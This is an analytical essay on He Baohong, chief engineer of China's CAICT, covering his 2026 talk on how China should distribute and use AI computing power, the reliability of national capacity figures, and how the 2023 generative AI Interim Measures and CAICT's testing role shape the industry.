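# He Baohong on large models, computing power and AI industry governance

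## Who He Baohong is and what CAICT does

He Baohong (何宝宏; He is the family name) is chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT; 中国信通院), a state research institute under China's industry ministry. CAICT studies telecommunications, cloud computing and artificial intelligence, drafts technical standards, and tests companies' products. His only recent talk with a dated press report was about the computing power behind AI. It covered chips and data centres, where China should build them, and which work should go to which place. Because CAICT is close to the ministry, his remarks interest people outside engineering, but it is also hard to tell his own views from the institution's.

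Press reports of September 2026 identify He Baohong as CAICT's chief engineer. One is *中国信通院总工程师何宝宏：构建差异化算力布局体系*, a news brief on a conference speech by Han Zhongnan, a reporter for the financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), published on 12 September. He Baohong probably headed CAICT's Cloud Computing and Big Data Research Institute before that, but the brief gives only his present post, and it is unclear when he changed jobs.

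The missing date matters because the institute was publishing on large AI models in those years. In December 2023 it and the AI company SenseTime issued 商汤和中国信通院's *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), a study of how trustworthy such models are. Ant Group, Alibaba and Baidu contributed, and a ministry laboratory for AI testing supported the work. If He Baohong still ran the institute that winter, he was presumably responsible for the study. If he had already been promoted, his connection with it was looser. Either way, the names on the cover are those of a company and an institute, so the study is evidence of CAICT's position, not his own. The institute has continued to publish with companies. On the day of his September 2026 speech, 证券时报 also reported a new study of affordable computing power that CAICT had written with a Beijing technology company, and quoted one of the institute's department heads on it.

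### CAICT and its ministry

CAICT (中国信通院) dates from 1957, according to a profile on the website of the Car Connectivity Consortium, an industry group. In Chinese law it is a public institution (事业单位), the category for state bodies that do research, teaching and similar work outside government departments. CAICT described itself in its *新基建产品手册* ("new infrastructure product manual", 2020) as a research institution directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), described it as a state-run think tank under the ministry.

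The product manual illustrates what "directly under" means in practice. In February and March 2020 the Communist Party's top leadership called for faster construction of 5G networks, data centres and the industrial internet. By April CAICT had a catalogue of research and services ready in seven fields, from 5G to blockchain, which it offered to local governments and companies that wanted to build this infrastructure. A Western think tank would have published a commentary, whereas CAICT included some commentary in the preface and used the rest of the manual to list its services.

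People move between the two bodies as well. *中国信通院院长余晓晖：从单点技术应用向全链条生态融合* (刘 and 淡, 2026) reports that Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖), president of CAICT, presented a collection of case studies on 24 July at an Asia-Pacific meeting that the ministry hosted in Chengdu. *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级* (周, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, covers a speech on 23 September at a telecommunications exhibition in Beijing by a vice-minister whose name has the same three characters. The two are almost certainly one person, since the field is the same and the dates fit a promotion in late summer, but this is an inference, and Xinhua's article doesn't mention CAICT.

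ITU's *YU Xiaohui*, a 2014 speaker profile on the website of the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists Yu as chief engineer of "CATR of MIIT". CATR was CAICT's name at the time. Yu, who later became president of the academy and very probably a vice-minister, therefore once held the post that He Baohong holds today. A person in that post is unlikely to contradict the ministry in public, and a recommendation from He Baohong may be an early sign of policy or a repetition of existing policy. Short press reports seldom give enough detail to tell which.

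CAICT does research for policymakers, develops standards and tests products. The career of Xin Yongfei, deputy head of CAICT's policy and economic research department in 2017, illustrates the research. According to his ITU speaker profile, *Xin Yongfei*, he carried out projects for the ministry and for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, and helped make policies such as Made in China 2025, the government's plan for upgrading manufacturing. CAICT also publishes for general readers, including an annual white paper on computing power. In the 2022 edition, CAICT found that China's computing power had grown faster than the world average despite the pandemic. That may well be right, but CAICT is the ministry's own institute and was measuring the performance of an industry under that ministry.

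A product standard lists what a product must be able to do, and a test checks a product against that list. CAICT's testing business is called China Telecommunication Technology Labs, but much of its testing of cloud and AI services runs under the label "trusted" (可信). Tianyi Cloud, the cloud company of the state-owned carrier China Telecom, announced in July 2023 that its platform for training AI models had passed two CAICT assessments (天翼云, 2023). One of them followed a document whose title translates as "technical capability requirements for trusted computing power service platforms", part three of which covers platforms for AI.

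That announcement came at the Trusted Cloud Conference in Beijing, which CAICT organised with the China Communications Standards Association. In a second notice, 天翼云 (2023) reported that the company also received several certifications and awards there and started work with CAICT on a white paper about how state-owned enterprises use the cloud. At the next year's conference, according to 天翼云's *云启智能新纪元 可信未来共前行* (2024), CAICT released its yearly white paper on cloud computing, published a guide for state-owned enterprises jointly with Tianyi Cloud, and passed Tianyi Cloud in several assessments and gave it "best practice" awards.

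There is a reasonable case for having one body do all this. People who test products learn what a standard can realistically require, and a hospital or city government that cannot inspect a data centre can go by the test results. But CAICT tested Tianyi Cloud and co-wrote with it in the same week, which gave it some reason to be lenient. The company's notices are not enough to judge whether it was, since companies advertise the tests they pass. It would help to know how many platforms fail.

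### Large models and the machines behind them

A large model (大模型) is an AI model with very many parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it produces. Its developers train it on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are the best known. In a talk reported by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), Zheng, a computer science professor at Tsinghua University, divided a large model's life into five stages: acquiring data, preparing the data, training, fine-tuning and inference. The first three stages produce the general-purpose model.

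Suppose a tourist photographs a restaurant menu and asks a phone app to translate it. Months earlier, a company trained the model behind the app by running an enormous quantity of text and pictures through it on thousands of chips, adjusting its parameters slightly with each pass to improve its predictions. The app's maker may then have fine-tuned the model, which means training it a little further on menus and the names of dishes. When the tourist presses the button, a computer runs the photograph through the finished model and sends back a translation, a step called inference. A company trains a given model once or a few times, over weeks or months, and nobody outside notices a day's delay. Inference happens every time somebody presses the button, while that person waits. Much of the argument about where to build data centres comes from this difference.

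Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) defines computing power (算力) broadly, as is usual in China, as the capacity to process data, including storage and networks as well as calculation. English speakers in the AI industry say "compute" and mostly mean chips, while Chinese officials mean something closer to a utility, which the state can plan, build and trade across regions much as it does electricity. An intelligent computing centre (智算中心) is a data centre equipped mainly with AI chips, and "intelligent computing power" is the capacity of machines with such chips, as distinct from ordinary servers.

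The unit for all this is the EFLOPS, a billion billion floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one simple sum, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a decimal part. If all eight billion people on earth did one sum every second, they would need about four years to match what a machine of one EFLOPS does in a single second. (Chips get through more sums per second when the sums are less precise, so two EFLOPS figures are comparable only if they assume the same precision.)

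*人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by CAICT's planning institute on the uses of AI computing infrastructure, gives rough sizes for a single computing centre. Training a general-purpose large model from scratch takes a cluster of about ten thousand AI chips with EFLOPS-scale capacity. About a tenth of that capacity is enough to train or fine-tune a model with tens of billions of parameters or fewer, or to run a finished model. A city's mid-sized centre is therefore useful for inference and fine-tuning, but not for training a general-purpose large model from scratch.

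The national figures are far larger. Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, cited a ministry figure of 788 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power at the end of June 2025. By September 2026, Zhou gave a figure of 2,185 EFLOPS in the Xinhua report on Yu's speech. That is about 2.8 times the earlier figure after about fifteen months, well above the growth of just over 40 per cent that Global Times reported as the forecast for the whole of 2025. Very large-scale construction could explain the jump, as could a change in what the ministry counts. Both figures measure capacity, not utilisation, which is how much of that capacity does useful work over a given period.

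### The record of his public talks

Only one public talk by He Baohong since 2023 can be traced to a dated report. On 12 September 2026 he spoke at the China Computing Power Conference (2026中国算力大会) in Langfang, a city between Beijing and Tianjin, about how the country should distribute its computing power and why it should now put quality ahead of scale. No talk can be traced from 2023 to 2025, when Chinese companies rushed to compete with ChatGPT and the government issued its Interim Measures, the 2023 rules for generative AI services. As a senior CAICT engineer, he very probably spoke about both, but a claim about his views needs a dated source that names him, and CAICT's conferences and publications from the period don't establish what he thought.

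The three reports of the 2026 talk all rest on the account of one Securities Times reporter, who had already filed two other stories from the conference that morning. The Securities Times published its brief at 11:07 a.m. The website of the National Business Daily followed at 11:11 with 每经网's *中国信通院总工程师何宝宏：构建差异化算力布局体系* (2026), and the business news service Yicai at 11:14 with 第一财经's *中国信通院总工程师何宝宏：构建差异化算力布局体系* (2026). Both credited the Securities Times and printed the same paragraph almost word for word.

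The paragraph is a paraphrase and contains no quotations. Han attributed the opening sentence to He Baohong with the verb 表示, "stated". The recommendations that follow have no grammatical subject, which is normal in Chinese, and a reader naturally takes them to be his. He Baohong probably did say them, but he may have been presenting CAICT's findings rather than arguing for his own views, since he was at a computing power conference as its chief engineer and CAICT publishes on computing power every year.

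MIIT also has a chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong (钟志红), who addressed the conference the same morning. 证券时报 reported that Zhong called for better use of computing resources and stronger links between regions. He Baohong's recommendations are similar in content and wording. He may share the ministry's view, may have helped to form it, or may have been deferring to it as a subordinate. A one-paragraph paraphrase of his remarks is not enough to tell which.

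The brief is good evidence that He Baohong, speaking as CAICT's chief engineer, made a set of recommendations about computing power on a particular day. It isn't a reliable guide to his wording or to the weight he gave each point, and it includes almost none of his reasons. Its only reference to AI regulation is a phrase about rules and supervision for computing power, and it doesn't mention the safety of large models. A transcript would supply his reasoning, and his slides would show which figures he relied on.

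## Computing power and the industrial use of large models

In his talk of 12 September 2026, He Baohong went beyond the general call to put quality ahead of scale. In the single paragraph that the Securities Times printed, he said what different regions should do, what new computing centres should contain, how to cool and power them, and what rules the market needs.

### What he recommended

He Baohong divided China into three types of region. Advantaged regions (优势地区) should improve their existing data centres, fill gaps where demand is pressing, and concentrate on uses with high added value. Growing regions (成长型地区) should strengthen their regional hubs and let industrial applications guide upgrades to storage, computing and networks. Resource-rich regions (资源型地区), presumably those with cheap land and electricity, should take on model training, storage of rarely used "cold" data, and other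 work that doesn't need an immediate response. They also need better network links to the outside and more of an industry around their data centres.

Han named no provinces, but some places already take a similar approach. The day before the talk, Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei signed an agreement to build a corridor of computing supply around the capital. Chongqing's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan for an energy and computing hub, supports companies that help build a computing base for the city in Xinjiang, far to the north-west.

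For new intelligent computing centres, he recommended installing storage and networks at the same time as the chips. Expensive chips sit idle while they wait for data. The talk's term for this combination was "comprehensive computing power" (综合算力), which CAICT's white paper on how to assess it, *中国综合算力评价白皮书* (2023), defines as computing, storage and data transport together. CAICT put China's storage at more than 1,000 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) at the end of 2022, and Gu cited a ministry figure of more than 1,680 for June 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in two and a half years. Intelligent computing power nearly tripled in the year that followed, so some centres may well have more chips than their storage can supply with data.

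He also wanted a complete supporting chain of chips, servers, databases and models, and very likely meant a domestic one. Han's paraphrase has no word for "domestic", but "extending and strengthening the chain" (延链强链) is a common phrase in Chinese policy on home-grown supply.

On energy, he recommended liquid cooling, energy-saving refits and closer coordination between computing and the electricity supply (算电协同), so that data centres use more clean power. Liquid carries heat away from densely packed chips better than air does. Coordination with the grid works best for jobs that can wait. An operator can slow a training run when wind power drops and speed it up again later, but a tourist translating a menu needs an answer immediately. Training's flexibility is a second reason, besides cheap land, to send it to resource-rich regions.

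The last group of recommendations concerned rules for pricing, trading, accounting for value and compliance. Computing time is hard to price because an hour on one chip may be worth several hours on another. The ministry was already working on pricing, and in July Xie Cun (谢存), the head of its communications bureau, had promised standards for market-based pricing and for assessing computing services.

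Little of the talk was new as policy. MIIT's 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, issued with the Communist Party's cyberspace office and others, already combined expansion with better energy efficiency and lower carbon emissions, and set metrics for each year from 2023 to 2025. But its main aim was more capacity, particularly for supercomputing and AI, whereas He Baohong put quality first. Eleven days after the talk, according to Xinhua, MIIT vice-minister Yu still called for computing facilities to grow in capacity as well as quality (扩容提质). He Baohong also left room for new centres, so his "shift" is a change of priority rather than a halt to building.

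Without dated remarks from 2023 to 2025, it is impossible to tell whether his own views have shifted. His two points about large models in industry in the 2026 talk were that industrial applications should lead upgrades in growing regions and that real business demand (真实业务需求) should drive the building of computing, storage and networks.

### What the capacity figures count

The 2,185 EFLOPS that Xinhua reported in September was the total for the end of June. 周 and 唐 (2026) had already reported it in July, in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, measured at FP16 precision, which uses 16 bits for each number. They also reported growth of 177 per cent over the year. Adding 177 per cent to the 788 EFLOPS of June 2025 gives 2,183, which matches apart from rounding. The ministry therefore treats the two figures as one series, and the total nearly tripled in twelve months rather than the fifteen that a September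 date would imply.

Two intermediate figures make the growth look less abrupt. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) reported a ministry total of 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025, and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reported 1,882 EFLOPS for the end of March. If the 2025 figure is for the end of the year, China added about 400 EFLOPS a quarter in the second half of 2025 and about 300 a quarter in the first half of 2026. This looks like steady construction on a huge scale. The numbers could look the same if the ministry had gradually widened what it counts, but the matching growth rate makes a sudden change of method less likely.

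The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave a different total, putting intelligent computing capacity at 2.4 million PFLOPS, or 2,400 EFLOPS, at the end of June, 50.9 per cent more than at the end of 2025 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). That growth rate implies 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, exactly the ministry's number. The two bodies seem to differ only over June, by about a tenth, perhaps because the institute compared its own June count with the ministry's December count.

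Older figures differ much more. For 2022, CAICT's annual white paper on computing power, *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023), puts China's total computing power of all kinds at 180 EFLOPS based on data centres and 302 EFLOPS based on the servers that manufacturers shipped over six years. The larger figure gave China 33 per cent of the world's computing power. IT之家's *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：2030 年中国算力有望占到全球 30%* (2026) reported that the engineer Wu Hequan (邬贺铨) forecast at the September 2026 conference that China could reach 30 per cent by 2030. Unless Wu expects China's share to fall, he was using a different measure.

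Computing power totals also depend on the precision used to measure them. At a Shanghai exhibition in July, Huawei showed a machine of 1,024 linked AI chips that delivers 1 EFLOPS at FP8 precision and 2 EFLOPS at the coarser FP4, according to 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026"超节点"密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. An official could therefore double the reported national total by changing the precision, without adding any chips. The ministry's use of FP16 guards against this, as long as the ministry doesn't change it.

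### Idle chips and scarce chips

The argument that probably lies behind his recommendations is not hard to reconstruct:

1. Computing capacity is unevenly used.
2. Different kinds of work need different kinds of capacity.
3. Real business demand should therefore decide what to build and where.

The evidence for uneven use is good, though it includes few figures. In the preface to its November 2025 report, CAICT's planning institute wrote that loads at AI computing centres vary widely, and that centres led by local governments or state investment platforms in particular have yet to prove their full value. In effect, this politely says that some of them are underused. The criticism carries some weight because CAICT has little reason to embarrass the local governments that buy its services.

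Operators make similar claims. Cao Zhiguang (曹志广), an executive at a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, told Guiyang Daily in July 2026 that scheduling work across centres had raised utilisation on the national supercomputing network from under 50 per cent to full load. Sugon sells such systems, and "full load" may only mean that customers have booked every chip, not that every chip is busy. An article on the news site 环球网 reported an average improvement of 40 per cent at connected centres in 2024. For a centre that started at 30 per cent, that could mean a rise to 42 per cent if the increase is relative, or to 70 per cent if it is in percentage points.

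The ministry's closest national figure to a utilisation rate is an occupancy rate of 71.4 per cent for June 2026, which 周 and 唐 reported with the capacity total. Occupancy measures how full the racks are, but a full rack can still hold idle chips, so the figure does not establish a minimum level of utilisation.

A hypothetical city owns a computing centre with a capacity of 1 EFLOPS and a utilisation of 30 per cent. Useful work equals capacity times utilisation times time, so over a day of 86,400 seconds the centre does 1 × 0.3 × 86,400 = 25,920 billion billion useful operations. Building a second centre of the same size and keeping it equally busy would double the total to 51,840 billion billion. Raising utilisation at the first centre to 60 per cent would achieve the same total without paying for a second centre.

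The equivalence does not always hold. A centre that is already 60 per cent busy cannot double its utilisation. A company that needs 2 EFLOPS in one cluster to finish a training run on time gets little help from a busier 1 EFLOPS centre. And if the first centre is underused because demand is low, a second adds nothing, and utilisation across the two falls to 15 per cent. This last case should worry local governments most, and He Baohong's advice is most useful there.

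The obvious objection is that China has enough customers but too few chips. Tang Daosheng (汤道生), who runs the cloud business of the internet company Tencent, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that the company had never had quite enough computing infrastructure. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 per cent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, which was below its target, and its president blamed the supply of GPUs, the chips most used for AI. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent 31.9 billion yuan, about 40 per cent of its total for 2025. An executive at the Chinese GPU company Moore Threads also told 杨 that supply could not keep up with demand, but chip sellers have an interest in saying so. Tencent's account is more persuasive because it is a buyer, although its president also had to explain a missed target to investors. Rising prices also suggest a shortage, and in April 每经网 carried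 a forecast by the chief scientist of the state-owned China Electronics that they would keep rising in the short term.

Computing power can be scarce even while chips sit idle, because the idle chips are often not the ones buyers want. Software written for one maker's chip usually needs rework before it runs well on another's, so a half-empty municipal centre with a mix of chips is of little use to Tencent. CAICT's 2026 study of AI computing services, *智能算力服务研究报告*, lists mixed hardware, network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply to demand as constraints on the industry.

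There is no record of He Baohong replying to this objection. His call for a full chain from chips to models comes closest, since more domestic chips would ease the shortage and common software would make idle machines easier to use, but this would take years. In the meantime, the shortage strengthens his case for utilisation, because a country that cannot buy all the chips it wants has more reason to make full use of the ones it has. It also weakens any suggestion that better management could replace new high-end capacity.

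### Which work can move

Training, fine-tuning and inference need clusters of different sizes, according to the planning institute. The institute added that training and inference centres also need different technical services and operating standards. A centre built for one job can't simply switch to the other when customers don't come.

These cluster sizes will soon be out of date. The institute associated a capacity of one EFLOPS with a cluster of ten thousand chips. Eight months later, Huawei was exhibiting a machine that reached that capacity at FP8 with about a thousand chips. The institute's figure may assume a different precision, so the gain is probably smaller than tenfold. Even so, a local government that writes "ten thousand chips" into a plan is specifying the wrong quantity.

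Some work also falls into more than one category. In a second article, 环球网 described a laboratory in Zhengzhou that designs antibody drugs using a physical simulation, which suits a supercomputer, and a model with tens of billions of parameters, which suits AI chips. Linking the two kinds of machine can cut the computing time from a month to a week. Dividing labour by region does not help with such a job unless the regions can share it.

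The distance between China's eight national computing hubs delays data transfer, and the same article put this delay at 20 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so it could cover some 4,000 kilometres of cable in that time, and engineers cannot shorten the delay much over such distances. CAICT's 2023 white paper already gave a one-way delay of under 20 milliseconds for the end of 2022.

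A round trip of 40 milliseconds is hardly noticeable to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer. It matters more for an AI agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, because fifty calls in a row would add two seconds. It matters most in a factory where a model has to stop a machine at once. The delay between hubs also excludes the delay from the hub to the user, which may be longer.

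He Baohong avoided the problem by sending resource-rich regions only work that can wait. This is safe but may be too cautious. If the delay between hubs is as low as the official figures suggest, much ordinary inference could also run in the west, and inference is where use is growing. Guiyang Daily reported that China's models processed more than 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day in March 2026, over a thousand times as many as two years earlier. Confining remote centres to training and cold storage would keep them out of much of that business.

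Cost and data may be bigger obstacles than delay. According to China Securities Journal, the yearly rent for a fast dedicated network between regions could once exceed a million yuan but has fallen to between 200,000 and 300,000. In the same newspaper, Tang called matching work to computing power a very complex optimisation problem in which the distance between data and chips is one of several factors. He Baohong's call for better outbound networks in resource-rich regions is a sensible response to both obstacles.

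### Who knows what demand will be

Uneven use and varied workloads do not by themselves mean that demand should decide what to build. They show that capacity and work need matching, which a well-informed planner could also do. The case for demand rests on the further claim that customers know more than planners, and the record gives some support to it. The forecast of 40 per cent growth for 2025 proved far too low: by the ministry's count, intelligent computing power doubled in six months. (The forecast may have used a different count, but hardly one different enough to close that gap.)

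Yet customers are not much better at forecasting demand. A company that had sized its data centre to the demand of March 2024 would have had far too little capacity by March 2026. The Moore Threads executive compared AI computing to railways and motorways, which a country builds for decades ahead. The comparison is too favourable to chip makers, because a railway is still useful after thirty years, whereas a chip loses most of its value in a few years as faster ones appear. An idle AI centre is therefore a much more expensive mistake than an idle branch line. This supports He Baohong's view, at least for the chips. Buildings, power lines and fibre last longer, so the argument for building them early is stronger.

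Industrial demand for computing power is particularly hard to judge. 周 and 唐 reported that more than 30 per cent of larger manufacturing companies use AI, but a company with one chatbot in its sales office may count as a user. Gu described how the train maker CRRC built a model that predicts how air flows around a high-speed train. A calculation that took days on a supercomputer now takes about ten seconds on one GPU, with results that deviate by less than 5 per cent. The model is a real industrial success, and each calculation needs far less computing than before. But CRRC's engineers may respond by testing hundreds of designs instead of one, and total demand would then rise. He Baohong wants planners in growing regions to be led by industry's applications, but they would have to guess whether those applications will raise or lower demand.

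Local governments, meanwhile, are still setting capacity targets. Chongqing's plan of June 2026 aims for the city to have 100 EFLOPS of schedulable AI computing power by 2027. The plan also sensibly sets targets for use, with 100 applications and more than 10,000 companies using computing power. But officials who must find 10,000 users by a deadline can do so with subsidies, and subsidised use looks much like real demand until the subsidies end.

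Fang Lei (方磊), of the computing company that wrote the study of affordable computing power with CAICT, offered a more market-minded answer in China Securities Journal. Fang argued that users should combine capacity from several suppliers themselves, because they care most about cost, and that the state should provide the network. He Baohong's position lies between this and planning. He assigned roles to regions from above but wanted demand to determine what each one builds. These are compatible only if builders can tell from prices what users need, so his brief recommendation on pricing and trading rules matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. Until such prices exist, a city's best evidence of demand is probably a contract signed by a paying customer before construction starts.

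## Governance as a help to industry

He Baohong's call for compliance rules in the computing market is the only remark on regulation that can be traced to him. No dated talk or text gives his opinion of the Interim Measures, of how to balance development and safety (发展和安全), or of trustworthy AI. His colleagues at CAICT have said more. They generally hold that rules, standards and tests help the AI industry to grow, because customers come to trust its products and companies know what the state expects of them. He Baohong may well agree, since he is chief engineer of an institute that writes standards, but this is a guess. The evidence for the view has to come from the law and from other people at CAICT.

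### What the Interim Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, adopted the Interim Measures in May 2023 and published them in July under the title *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Six other bodies agreed to them, including the police ministry, the state planning commission and the ministry that oversees CAICT. The rules took effect on 15 August 2023.

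The Measures bind anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, pictures, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China, including companies that let other firms' software call their model. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. A hospital that runs a model only for its own doctors is therefore exempt, but it would be bound if it put a chatbot for patients on its website.

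The exemption gives developers only limited relief, because a provider's duties also cover pre-training, which happens long before launch. A provider must train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. It must also take steps to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. An inspector can later ask where the data came from, how much there was and how people labelled it. A laboratory that keeps its model in-house can disregard these rules, but a company that hopes to launch a chatbot next year would be unwise to do so.

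Providers are also responsible for what their models produce. They must uphold "core socialist values", take measures against discrimination, and keep out content that the law already bans, including incitement against the state, pornography and harmful falsehoods. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

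Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the authorities through a filing (备案). The CAC had 302 generative AI services on file by the end of 2024, according to *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study by a Kobe University scholar (川島, 2025).

The Measures also contain a chapter on promoting the technology. It encourages home-grown algorithms, chips and software, shared training data and the opening of public data. It also calls for computing power to be shared and better used, which is close to what He Baohong recommended three years later. These clauses set no budget or deadline, and a company could not enforce them in court. In practice, they probably helped by showing local officials that they could safely support AI.

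### How the draft became milder

The CAC alone had published a stricter draft on 11 April 2023. In their English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) identified the draft's rules on training data and accuracy as new. Both sets of rules became weaker within three months.

The draft required generated content to be true and accurate. No developer could have complied with a strict reading of this, because every large model sometimes produces false statements, known as hallucinations. Under the final July text, providers are to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability. The draft also made providers guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data, while the final text only makes them work towards these qualities.

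The draft's scope clause covered developing products as well as using them to serve the public, according to *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*, a side-by-side comparison by the law firm 汉坤律师事务所 (2023). The July text also dropped "developing" and added the explicit exemption. Three of the firm's lawyers, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), judged in *平衡与发展* that this greatly reduced the burden on model research and reassured companies that wanted AI for internal work.

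The change in penalties was smaller than it sounds. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (普华永道, 2023), a briefing by the accounting firm PwC, points out that the CAC removed the draft's own fines and the power to end a service permanently. But the final text still subjects offenders to the penalties in four existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where no law applies, officials can warn a provider, order it to correct the fault and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

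川島 attributed the turn to resistance from developers and elsewhere in the government, and to a Politburo meeting on 28 April that called for attention to general-purpose AI and innovation as well as to risk. The resistance inside the government is a reasonable inference, since one agency issued the draft and seven issued the final text. One of the named critics, Cheng Ying (程莹), a senior engineer at CAICT, told a conference at Renmin University about two weeks after the draft appeared that a blanket demand for truthful data and output conflicted with how generative AI works. A vice-president of Baidu argued much the same. CAICT staff may seldom contradict their own ministry in public, but this draft came from another agency, so an engineer could side with the companies.

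After the revision, CAC official Luo Fengying presented the Measures as a way to promote generative AI and assured companies and universities that their research was unaffected, as reported in China Daily's *Experts stress generative AI security* (2023). The text of the Measures supports this description, but the guidance for applying them is stricter. 川島 described a technical document of February 2024 that requires developers to reject an entire data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful, and to filter the data they keep by keyword. 川島 also cited a Financial Times report that censors check, before a model's release, whether it refuses to discuss the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. The CAC relaxed demands that engineers could not meet but made almost no concessions on political content.

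### Does trust sell?

The argument that governance helps industry is roughly that businesses and public bodies adopt AI that they trust, and that clear rules, standards and tests create this trust. On this argument, the extra sales are worth more than the cost of compliance, so the industry gains.

None of these claims can be traced to He Baohong. The claim about trust is CAICT's. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023), a set of CAICT slides from before the April draft, opens with reasons for the public to distrust AI, such as a pair of glasses that reportedly fooled the face recognition on 19 phones. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (中国信息通信研究院, 2026), a January study of AI safety, CAICT wrote that safety problems seriously limit the technology's benefits. It added that the industry can keep growing only with a "safety core" (安全内核) inside the "flywheel" of development, in which innovation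 leads to use and use leads to more innovation.

The claim about tests is also CAICT's. At a Shanghai forum in July 2026, Wei Kai (魏凯), who heads its AI research institute, called evaluation a link between innovation and industrial use, according to 经济参考报's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026). The claim about costs is a reconstruction, but CAICT's conclusion that good governance is no obstacle to development depends on a similar assumption.

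CAICT's view of governance also covers more than safety rules. In March 2024 it joined six university institutes and law schools in proposing an AI law, and 川島 noted that the proposal included state-built computing infrastructure, subsidies and tax relief. Such measures can help an industry even if the law's safety rules do not.

There is some evidence that buyers care about trust. An executive of Yunji, a company that makes hotel robots, told 经济参考报 that customers used to worry mostly about data leaks but now ask why the AI made a particular decision and whether anyone can trace a fault afterwards. But companies have kept adopting large models quickly, even though CAICT's tests found hallucinations in more than 10 per cent of the output of language models and more than 30 per cent for models that also handle images. Many buyers evidently accept an unreliable product if it is cheap and an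 employee checks the results. Trust probably matters most where nobody can check in time, as in surgery or on a fast production line.

#### People who are not the customer

Buyers' trust does not help people who never bought the product. In Xinhua's *向善而行* (2026), Zhong Junhao (钟俊浩), secretary-general of Shanghai's AI industry association, compared AI rules with traffic rules, saying they exist so that everyone can move faster together. The comparison is good, but traffic rules also protect pedestrians, and car buyers would not necessarily pay for that protection.

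CAICT's January study includes such a case. Job applicants in the United States sued the software company Workday over a hiring tool that, they alleged, rejected people over 40 within seconds. An employer could be satisfied with such a tool. Government use raises the same problem in a more serious form. CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) lists more than 50 large models that Chinese provincial and local governments had deployed. Its translators at Georgetown University warned that officials who want to detect and suppress unrest early may use such models to intensify surveillance. In that case the buyer wants the surveillance that harms residents, and a model that officials use only internally falls outside the Interim Measures.

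The best reply is that the law doesn't leave these people to the market. The Measures require steps against discrimination, forbid harm to people's physical and mental health, and oblige providers to handle complaints. Ao Li (敖立), a vice-president of CAICT, gave another answer at an insurance forum on 20 October 2026. 澎湃新闻's *中国信通院敖立* (2026) reported his argument that protection can reduce AI risk to an acceptable level but never to zero, and that insurance can turn an unpredictable technical risk into a business cost companies can calculate.

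Insurance helps only when somebody would otherwise have to pay, and with AI agents it is often unclear who that is. 赵 (2026), a law scholar at Beihang University, explained in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* that the developer, the company that deploys the agent, a careless user and the creator of a malicious web page may all contribute to one accident. 赵 proposed giving each of them duties according to their actual control over the risk, and keeping logs so that victims can prove what happened. Without something like this, victims go uncompensated and insurers have no claims to price.

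So the argument from trust applies fairly well to harm to customers but poorly to harm to others. CAICT conceded part of this in January, when it wrote that industry alone can hardly manage problems such as job losses and emotional dependence on AI.

#### The promoter as tester

CAICT's tests create trust only if customers believe them, and CAICT has close ties to the companies. It worked through an industry alliance to draft AI safety commitments, which 22 companies had signed by January 2026, and it runs the website where they publish their progress. The same alliance tests models for safety. CAICT thanked Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for help with its study. In the study, it also complained that the industry lacks a joint testing scheme led by its leading companies. Such a scheme would give the companies being tested even more influence over the tests.

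In its defence, CAICT knows more about how large models fail than anyone else outside these companies. The hallucination figures also suggest that it will publish bad news, but they describe models in general, and a poor average doesn't embarrass any particular company. A second organisation with money at stake would be a stronger safeguard. If insurers took up Ao's idea and set premiums partly by CAICT's test results, they would lose money whenever the tests were too lenient, so they would have good reason to check them. For now, CAICT itself reports that different institutions' results are hard to compare, so customers may not be able to make sense of a second opinion.

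#### Who can afford to comply

The industry as a whole could gain from the rules while its small firms lose. Suppose testing and filing cost any company 1 million yuan, and each new customer brings in 50,000 yuan of profit. A company then needs 20 new customers to break even, which means growing by 1 per cent for a firm with 2,000 customers but by 50 per cent for a start-up with 40. These figures are invented, but any cost that doesn't shrink with the size of the company has the same effect.

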